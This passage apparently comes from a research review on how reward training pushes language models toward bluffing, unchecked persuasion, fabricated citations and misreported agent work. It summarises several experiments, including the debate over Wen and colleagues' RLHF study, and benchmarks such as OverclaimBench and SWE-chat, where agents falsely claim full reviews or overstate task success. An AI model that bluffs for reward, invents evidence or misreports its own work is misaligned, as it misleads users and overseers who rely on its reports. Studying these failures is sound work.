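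Before the depth-3 model's runs at 0.92 finished, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded the simulation's forecast that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, but they ended 20–47% honest, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery runs.

### The pull from correct programs

The baseline accounts for only the buggy functions, but half of the functions in the code training are correct. For a correct function, the answer "correct" gets a reward of $b$ and "buggy" gets none, so training makes the model more likely to say "correct". Because the model uses largely the same parameters to judge both kinds of function, it also becomes more likely to say "correct" about buggy ones.

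Let $h$ be the probability that the model says "buggy" about a given function. A group of answers can shift the verdict only if it contains both verdicts. On average, the size of the shift is proportional to $h(1-h)$ times the difference in what the two verdicts earn. A function on which the model is undecided counts for $\tfrac14$, and one on which it always gives the same verdict counts for nothing. Call the sum of $h(1-h)$ over the buggy functions $W_t$ and the sum over the correct ones $W_o$. The total push towards "buggy" on a buggy function is then proportional to

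$$W_t(\tilde p\, r - b) - s\,W_o\,c.$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the model's success rate with counterexamples, weighted towards the functions on which it still gives both verdicts. The amount $c$ is how much more the right verdict earns on a correct function, which in the code task is just $b$. Finally, $s$ measures how much of the push carries over from correct functions to buggy ones. At 0, nothing carries over, and at 1, an update on a correct function moves the verdict on a buggy one as much as an update on another buggy function would. Dividing by $W_t b$ gives the full condition for a training step to make the model more honest:

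$$\tilde p \cdot \frac{r}{b} > 1 + \kappa, \quad \text{where} \quad \kappa = \frac{s\,c\,W_o}{b\,W_t}.$$

The term $\kappa$ is the extra margin attempts need to overcome the pull from the correct functions. For the Qwen coder before training, Bottman and Oblomkov measured $\tilde p = 0.67$ and $\kappa = 0.92$. With $b = 0.3$ and $r = 0.51$, the left side is 1.14 and the right side is 1.92. Training should therefore push the coder towards bluffing at first, even though attempts earn more reward on average. Once the model is certain about the correct functions, $W_o$ and $\kappa$ shrink. The left side then only has to exceed 1, which it already does, so honesty should return.

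In the experiment, the share of buggy functions that the coder called buggy fell from 66% to 0% within 30 steps, then rose to 39% by step 100. Phi's share fell from 65% to 7%, then rose to 49% by step 200. A developer who looked at either run at step 40 would have thought the reward had permanently taught the model to bluff. Neither model had regained its starting level when training ended, so it is uncertain how complete the recovery on code would be. On depth-2 Datalog at 1.07 and 1.25, the dip was much smaller, from 99% to between 84% and 94%, and honesty then rose to 94–98%.

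Bottman and Oblomkov also trained the coder without any correct functions, which removes $\kappa$. After ten steps it called 92% of buggy functions buggy, against 26% in the ordinary run with the same payoffs. But after 30 steps it also called every correct function buggy. Both results were as predicted, though they come from a single run.

The pull also works in the other direction. If the reward for a working counterexample is high enough, the push towards "buggy" spills over onto correct functions and outweighs the push towards "correct". Bottman and Oblomkov used measurements taken before training to estimate the ceiling on this reward, which they put at a $pr/b$ of about 2.15–2.2 for both code models. The table shows the percentage of right verdicts on each kind of function at the end of training, from one run per row for each model.

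| $pr/b$ | Coder, buggy functions | Coder, correct functions | Phi, buggy functions | Phi, correct functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 | 80 | 65 | 74 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 | 97 | 49 | 94 |
| 2.00 | 74 | 79 | 66 | 78 |
| 3.00 | 93 | 45 | 87 | 52 |

At a ratio of 3, both models call about half of the correct functions buggy, although they get no reward for doing so. Half of the functions in the test set are buggy and half are correct, and the coder's overall accuracy on them was 73% before training, about 77% at a ratio of 2, and 69% at a ratio of 3. Someone who measured honesty only on buggy functions would have chosen the highest ratio and ended up with a worse code reviewer.

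### Paying generously, then cutting

The risk of bluffing is highest early in training, because $p$ is lowest and $\kappa$ is highest then. This suggests starting with a high reward for certificates and cutting it once the model has improved. A cut should be safe if the model's current success rate times the new $r/b$ is above 1.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained the depth-2 Datalog model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95. The model's success rate had risen to 0.87 by then, and recalculating with that rate puts the new ratio at 1.06. The model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps. Bluffs reappeared after the cut, reaching about 8% of answers, and then declined.

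At depth 3, the sharpened model served as the generously trained model. In three runs at a payoff where the original model's ratio was 0.92, the sharpened model's honesty never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%. The original model's honesty fell to 4–15% when it was trained at that payoff from the start.

When the generous phase at depth 2 used the lottery instead of the checker, the success rate stayed at 0.76. After the same cut, with the checker on, honesty fell to 29% before ending at 83%. Checking during the generous phase prevented a deep dip, but the model recovered without it, so the rule for when to cut may be stricter than necessary. Only one model per depth was trained with the generous phase, and nobody has tried the schedule on code, where the starting ratio would also have to stay below the ceiling.

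### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that answers "derivable" to every puzzle may have lost the ability to tell which ones are derivable. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input. They fitted it to the depth-2 Datalog model before the reward training, when it identified derivable puzzles with 99% accuracy, and then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

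These models called at most 1% of underivable puzzles underivable. Yet in random pairs of one derivable and one underivable puzzle, the probe scored the derivable one higher 92–99% of the time. Training had preserved the information the models needed to answer honestly, so losing it didn't cause the collapse.

But the probe's scores had shifted. With its original cutoff, it labelled 55–98% of the underivable puzzles derivable, in line with the models' false answers. If training had added a similar lean towards "derivable" on every puzzle, the scores would shift but their ranking would stay the same. The original model was also almost always right, so a probe fitted to it can't easily separate activity that tracks the truth from activity that tracks the answer the model is about to give.

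These models were bluffing in the sense that they earned reward for false claims because nobody checked them, while the distinction they needed was still present in the network. The probe doesn't show that a model used this information when it answered or represented its answer as false, let alone that it intended to mislead anyone. The case for calling it bluffing is even weaker for code, where Bottman and Oblomkov report no probe. The coder already missed about a third of the buggy functions before the reward training, and many of those misses were probably ordinary mistakes.

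### Would the threshold hold outside these experiments?

The largest model had 3.8 billion parameters, and the runs lasted 30 to 200 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov also rewarded the bluff on purpose. Every buggy function in the code task failed a hidden test, but the reward ignored those tests, so answering "correct" always earned $b$. A real test suite would catch some of the bugs. If it caught 80%, a bluff would earn a fifth as much on average, and by the same arithmetic the reward needed for a working counterexample would also fall to a fifth.

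The remaining bugs would still matter. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that test suites accept the same wrong programs every time, so a model could learn which kinds of bug are safe to ignore. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger make training stall or collapse. The rewarded bluff is an extreme case of the second kind, since a model can trigger it with one word.

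The models' initial fine-tuning may limit the results more than their size does. Before the reward training, Bottman and Oblomkov fine-tuned the Datalog and code models on worked examples, and these models begin each answer with the verdict. When the code model answers "buggy", it therefore does so before writing a counterexample, and it gets no reward if the counterexample fails.

A model that reasons first could look for a counterexample, then answer "buggy" if it finds one that works and "correct" otherwise. On a buggy function it would earn $pr + (1-p)b$ on average, which is more than $b$ whenever $r$ is larger than $b$, no matter how small $p$ is. Even well below the threshold in these experiments, such a model would have a reason to look for bugs, unless the search itself is penalized. It would still answer "correct" whenever it failed to find the bug, like the agent in the earlier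 example that tries and then bluffs.

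## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

In the experiments with proofs and counterexamples, the wording of a bluff did not affect its reward. Wording can matter with human judges, who may approve the same wrong answer if it is argued better. The judge's false positive rate, $f$, can then rise during training, which weakens the incentive to do the work.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge models' answers from before and after reinforcement learning. Other researchers have since found serious problems with how the models were trained.

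### Three scores for the same answer

Wen and colleagues kept three scores apart:

- *Correctness*, $R^*$, is whether the answer is right according to a key that people prepared without a time limit.
- *Human approval*, $R^{\text{human}}$, is whether a person with a few minutes to spare accepts the answer.
- The *training reward*, $R^{\text{train}}$, is an automatic stand-in for human approval.

One task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). The model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The other task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program was correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

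For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The task-specific one imitated people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the judges in a pilot study, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts. The correlation between different judges' verdicts was 0.63, and the correlation between judges' verdicts and true correctness was 0.49.

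Llama 2 answered the questions and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs. Each model had about 7 billion parameters. Both first learned to imitate example answers, then were trained with reinforcement learning to increase the training reward. The judges were 35 freelancers with experience of close reading and 10 students who knew Python. They saw outputs from before and after the reinforcement learning, on 250 problems per set-up, without knowing which version of the model had written them. The judges, who earned more for correct verdicts, had three minutes for a reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests.

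With a three-minute limit, a judge who reads 250 words a minute can read only 750 words of a passage that is several thousand words long.

### More approval without more right answers

| Training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
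| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of sudden changes in what models learn from rewards, reports a 1.8-point drop with the general reward. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

The false positive rates cover only the problems that both versions of the model got wrong, roughly 100 in each set-up. Each reading question had only two options, so when both versions were wrong, they had chosen the same answer. Only their arguments for it differed, and far more judges accepted the argument written after training.

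The error rate rose for most judges (71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% on programs), so a few gullible judges don't explain the result. The rise on programs is the least certain statistically ($p = 0.049$) because it comes from only ten judges. Judges didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on questions from both versions and spent slightly longer testing the later programs (558 seconds against 540).

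As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their false positive rate rose much less than it did with the stand-in rewards. On the reading questions, the explanations from the model trained this way were so unpersuasive that judges often answered "unsure". The smaller rise in false positives suggests that the misleading answers came mainly from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

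### What changed in the answers

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after reinforcement learning. Before, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the evidence looked more authoritative. One wrong answer, about the economics of free academic journals, included statistics that Wen and colleagues identify as fabricated. The judge gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing with the answer.

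Wrong programs written before the training typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but some written after it passed all three to five of the judge's tests. In one case, the judge's tests caught an earlier program that passed 58.3% of the official tests but missed a later one that passed only 26.8%. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges found them harder to read and relied more on testing.

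Some of this is improvement by ordinary standards. The later programs had fewer of the common slips that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Removing those slips makes a program better, but it also takes away the judge's easiest way to tell if the program is still wrong.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe on the network's internal activations. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared, but it did little better than chance on the model trained with the two-test reward. Networks may represent unintended errors differently from planted ones, or this network may not have represented the programs as wrong.

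### What the models and the reward could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published their challenge in December 2025, and it later appeared in the blog track of the ICLR 2026 conference as *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning its code for the general reward. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. But each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Looking for the reason, they found that the code had cut off most of the text.

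| Set-up | What the reward was based on | What the model could read | Retested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | Question, options and argument, but never the passage | The opening of the passage, too little to answer 86–88% of questions | No |
| Questions, general | The same, with a reward model trained on general chat | The same | Yes, without human judges |
| Programs | Two easy tests, with programs limited to 384 tokens | Problem statements, about a third of them cut short | No |

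GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produced the 86–88% estimate by comparing the full and shortened passages. On those questions, the model being trained could only guess and then argue for its guess. A reward model without the passage could penalise a wrong guess only through clues in the wording.

The flaws in the work on programs are milder. A strict length limit may have favoured dense code, which would explain some of the loss of readability, and a model shown half a problem may write extra branches to cover the missing part. Chandna and colleagues didn't test these explanations, and they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts to the problems explained most of the effect on programs.

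They did correct the set-up with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, which meant switching to Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and gave the reward model clearer instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

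Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs contradicts this. In that run, they cut the passages again but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new instructions therefore removed the effect even without the full text, and Chandna and colleagues didn't test which was responsible. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls. That criterion would miss a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, which is close to what the human judges encountered in the original experiment.

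They describe their evidence as partial. They retested one set-up out of three and had no human judges, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They argue that the flaws alone are serious enough to threaten the paper's conclusions, and that the effect sizes are probably much too large. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

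The original team replied that it had restricted the reward model deliberately. It argued that a person in a hurry can't check a long document, and that the judges in the earlier debate experiments that supplied the human ratings hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, including a tool that checked quotations, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction. An appendix table does list the task-specific reward model's inputs, which don't include the passage, but a reader could easily miss that. The original team also defended shortening the texts, saying that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones.

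Hiding the passage from the reward model reasonably imitates a judge who sees only the agent's account. It is much harder to defend hiding it from the model being trained as well, because effort then couldn't help on most questions, and even an excellent judge would have had little real work to reward.

### What survives the challenge

Nobody has disputed that human judges accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. The reward models never saw the passages, but the human judges did, so the trained models' arguments also persuaded people who could have checked them, given more time. The experiment shows that this kind of training can make wrong answers more convincing. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF does so, because a competent developer would try to give the model the text it has to answer questions about.

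The result on programs has held up best, although it isn't strictly about human approval, because the reward came from two easy tests that imitated what hurried judges do. A developer who relies on a weak test suite gives much the same reward, and the result suggests that a model trained on it will write programs that also get past people who write similar tests.

Nobody has established whether the remaining mistakes of Chandna and colleagues' repaired model are more convincing than before. Accuracy can improve while $f$ rises. Suppose $f$ rose from 46.7% to 70.2% in the repaired set-up, as it did in the original. Wrong answers would fall from 51% to 28% of the total, and answers that are both wrong and approved would fall from about 24% to 20%. Users would receive fewer undetected errors overall, but would catch a smaller share of the errors. At the original set-up's accuracy, the same rise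 in $f$ would increase undetected errors from about 22% to 35% of all answers.

### Errors in a confident tone

People may miss more errors in confident writing whether or not the model was trained on human approval. If they do, a reward based on their judgements will favour a confident tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this by instructing models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Online workers then marked factual errors in the outputs without seeing the instructions. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

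The workers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the tone was assertive. The bias was clearest in the cautious answers, where workers found more factual errors than in answers written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter. The researchers knew what they were testing for, so their marks aren't a fully independent standard.

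In a separate experiment, one group of workers gave 900 outputs an overall score and another group marked specific errors. Refusals lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, presumably because they take more work to notice than a refusal does. A reward model fitted to such scores would penalize a wrong answer less than a refusal. In the bug-fixing example, $f$ would be larger than $c$, the approval rate for admitting failure.

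Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, which may be because confidence impresses people or because better answers tend to sound more confident. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in many other ways.

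A newer human study, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), questions whether the ratings reflect settled opinions. Wu asked people to choose between texts, then secretly swapped some of their choices. People failed to notice 91% of the swaps. When Wu corrupted half of the preferences used to train a reward model, picking outputs by their reward was no better than picking at random, yet the reward model's scores kept rising. People who don't notice a swap aren't necessarily easy to persuade of something false, so the findings are more relevant to how noisy approval is than to how models exploit it.

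### Training to win over an audience

If rewarding approval makes models mislead, they should also do so on tasks other than reading questions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF on a benchmark called Marketplace. After RLHF, evaluators were more satisfied with the answers, but unverified claims rose by 55.6% and paltering (misleading people with technically true statements) rose by 57.8%. A separate comparison on other material found rises of only about 8–10%.

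In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model received a source text, such as a product description, and instructions to stay faithful to it. The model wrote two versions of the message, and 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. They saw only the messages, so they couldn't compare a pitch with the product description.

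El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the finished messages against their source texts. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

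| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

For sales, the checker flagged misrepresentation. For the other two tasks, the column shows what El and Zou call disinformation, which in practice means any number that wasn't in the source text. For example, one post reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the news article had reported at least 78. An unsupported number can still be true, so these aren't exactly rates of false claims.

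The headline figures sound more dramatic because they are relative. The abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the method that raised it by 14.0% gained 5.9 points.

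Approval and unsupported claims didn't always rise together. Llama's posts won more likes and contained fewer invented numbers, while Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more deceptive with almost no gain in sales. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of short biographies. The gains in approval persisted, and misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average. Disinformation in the election task didn't change on average, and on social media it rose by only 9%.

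The checker adds uncertainty. El and Zou found that its verdicts mostly matched human labels on 20 examples of each kind of behaviour. But 20 examples can't rule out an error rate of a few per cent, which is as high as many of the rates in the table.

A simulated audience may also reward things that real people wouldn't. Some of the biographies belong to film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims. To see whether the gains would carry over to real people, they showed participants pairs of sales pitches from Llama, one written before training and one after. Participants preferred the pitch written after training in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result.

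This is evidence that the simulation predicts which pitch people like, but not that deception wins them over. The test covered 49 products, and 2.6% of the trained model's pitches contained misrepresentation, so only about one of the 49 would have contained any. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives much stronger evidence about real people. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and most of them talked with AI models instructed to change their minds on a political issue. The researchers trained a reward model on more than 56,000 of these conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the person's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. On openly available models,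 this raised the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points. The shift produced by a small model rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o.

The most persuasive conversations were full of checkable claims. Telling models to use facts and evidence shifted listeners' views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling them to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Listeners can easily notice that an argument makes many factual claims, but they can't check 25 of them during a nine-minute chat.

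These models, however, were told to persuade and were rewarded for changing people's opinions. A developer who asks people whether an answer is correct is at least trying to reward the truth. The study shows how selecting for persuasion affects accuracy, but not how much ordinary quality ratings also select for persuasion.

### Fake citations in released models

Citations are a good test of whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing, because a reader can see at a glance whether an answer has sources but needs time to check that they exist. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, medicine and other sciences to twelve openly available versions of language models. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and others had been trained further, including on preferences. The rate of made-up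 citations was 4.8% before this further training and 56.7% after.

Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models but not in the base models. Naboulsi found that asking for a longer answer accounted for only part of the rise. He also built a simple preference model based only on surface features of citations, not on whether the sources existed. It scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

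These results are what we would expect if training had rewarded the look of scholarship. But Naboulsi also predicted in advance that the increase would be largest where the incentive to invent a source is strongest, and it was not. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply sources they don't have. No human raters took part, and Naboulsi's answer to the question is "possibly, but not proven".

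To settle whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing, researchers would have to change only the reward during training. Wen and colleagues did this on a small scale. When they rewarded correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, misleading answers became much less common. Nobody has published the same comparison, with human judges, for a model that could read the whole passage.

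## How often do current agents misreport their own work?

Most of the models in the experiments above were small or are now old. For agents in everyday use, researchers can measure misreporting more directly by comparing an agent's final report with the record of its run. They look for overclaims, which are statements that the agent did something the record shows it did not do. Researchers don't need to guess the agent's intentions to make this comparison. An agent can overclaim even when its work turns out well.

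Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench for this purpose. It consists of five file reviews, each ending in a one-page brief:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a check of a company's cloud configuration (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a review of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next round of work (519 files)

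Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. That left 1,140 runs.

Little prevented the agents from reading every file. All the tools worked, and even the largest set of files filled only 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models. Those eight ran in the command-line programs their developers offer to customers. The prompts also asked each agent to describe how it had scoped its review, which gave it an obvious place to disclose any skipped files.

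To measure coverage, Smyth and colleagues listed the lines in each file that appear in no other file. A file counted as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of a tool the agent used. A search that returned one such line was therefore enough, though seeing only the file's name was not. Files read by subagents, which the main agent starts to do part of the work, also counted.

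This standard is lenient. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs when it had seen only 57% of their lines. The run still counted as complete because the agent had seen part of every file.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's report was misleading, either because it falsely claimed a full review (52.8%) or because it didn't mention the gap (27.5%). Agents admitted the gap in the other 19.6%.

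A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the incomplete runs into these groups by comparing each report with the list of untouched files. Smyth and colleagues had it judge every case eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or left something out. The repeated judgements show that the judge is consistent, but people might still distinguish false claims from omissions differently.

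### False claims and silence

Some of the false claims greatly overstated how much the agent had read. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the payments service's 221 files, then wrote that it had read all 221 and that this was "not a sample".

Omissions can be harder to recognise. In its report on the same service, GPT-5.6 Terra said it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but Terra had never opened 85 of those modules, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent what is in it. In the planning task, Gemini wrote that it had "evaluated the 210 issue packets", but it had opened only 24 of the 519 files that made them up.

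The eight proprietary models differ sharply in how they mislead. The percentages in this table are shares of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | False claim of a full review | Gap left unmentioned | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
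| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |

The Claude models mostly either admitted the gap or made a false claim, while Grok usually said nothing about it. When both false claims and silence are counted, Opus 5 has the lowest rate of all twelve models, and Grok is level with Fable 5. Grok would look by far the most honest if only false claims were counted. The four open-weight models misled readers in 65.0–85.1% of their incomplete runs, mostly through false claims.

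The prompts asked about scope, so an agent that lists what it covered but not what it skipped has answered only part of the question, and it seems fair to count that omission as misreporting. The same models could also answer well. In one proof review, Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, broke that number down by folder, and named the largest group of unread proofs as the main gap in its report.

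The tasks also contained planted defects, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The false claim probably did not cause the extra misses, since agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time if they had read all the lines needed to identify it and 1.8% of the time if they had not. But a reader who believes the claim has no reason to look again. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of those runs were on the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot, but their readers knew that some files remained unread.

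An agent can also misreport the contents of a file it has read. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to approve a single faulty proof. In the runs where the model approved it, it restated the faulty step in corrected form without mentioning the change. It also claimed to have checked the argument line by line and found every step justified, although the faulty step was the only one in the file with no justification. OverclaimBench's coverage measure can't catch this kind of false report, because the agent did open the file.

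The 67.9% figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with nested folders partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. An agent asked to review five short files would probably read them all.

### Splitting the work among subagents

If agents skip files because there are so many, splitting the files among several agents should help. Smyth and colleagues tested this with the three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models, requiring subagents in 600 runs and banning them in another 600.

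| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with untouched files | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Subagents made misleading reports less common overall because agents completed more reviews. But when a review was incomplete, agents using subagents were less likely to disclose that in the report. This drop in disclosure came from the Claude models, since the GPT models' reports were already misleading in more than 93% of incomplete runs without subagents.

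The two sets of incomplete runs may not be comparable. Opus 5 left 28 reviews incomplete when it worked alone and only six when it used subagents, and an agent that has missed just a few files has less reason to suspect a gap. A main agent may also see only a summary of its subagents' work, so it could repeat a false claim without having seen the evidence against it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities and safety tests), which acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

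### Reports from ordinary programming

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-chat, a collection of conversations in which programmers used coding agents for their own purposes in public software projects. They took one report from each of a random set of sessions and checked its claims against the record of the work up to that point. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

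A claim is unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes further than the record supports. This is broader than an overclaim. If an agent changes some code and reports that the bug is gone, the claim is unfaithful when the record doesn't back it up, even if the agent sincerely expected the change to work. Leaving something out counts only if it makes a claim in the report false or unsupported.

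A report also contains several claims, and a single unfaithful claim is enough to put it among the 37%. When Yang and colleagues used these reports to test an automatic detector, they had firm verdicts on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, or nearly six per report. The detector's published error rates imply that roughly a fifth of those claims were unfaithful.

Yang and colleagues caution that 37.24% describes their sample and is not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They couldn't settle every claim, and reports from long sessions were less likely to be selected than reports from short ones. The programmers had also chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical users.

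To find out what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make, Yang and colleagues turned to a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted these into four categories, with some claims belonging to more than one:

- *Overstated task success* (69.3%): the agent claims more than the work achieved. One agent added code to create missing database tables and stated that this ensured the tables would exist. When the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared, because the routine that the new code called was discarding every instruction it should have run.
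- *Misreported observations* (13.3%): the agent gets an action, a number or the result of a check wrong. One agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when the folder held 10.
- *Faulty technical explanations* (12.4%): the agent presents a guess about a cause as established, or states an incorrect rule. One agent blamed a particular audio component for a program's silence, although nothing it had observed singled out that component.
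- *Misattributed evidence* (8.3%): the agent credits real work or a real result to the wrong thing. After sending off a fix, one agent reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version.

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. The passing tests would have reassured a reviewer, but they didn't show that the user had received the changes.

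One more sentence would often have made a report accurate. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that the test succeeded but that startup in the real program was still unchecked.

### What a false report costs the user

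Yang and colleagues also found that after a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.29 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of the agent's time. The median was only 5.57 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes, which raised the average. These times include the agent's responses and the programs it ran, but not the pauses while users read, tested or typed, so they don't measure how much of their own time users lost.

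Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these conversations, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. Some of it was probably about the broken software rather than the report. When Yang and colleagues excluded the messages in which users first challenged a claim, the rate was still 30.71%.

These extra messages come from false reports that somebody caught. A false report that nobody challenges adds no messages, but another programmer or agent may later build on it.

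### Counting complaints

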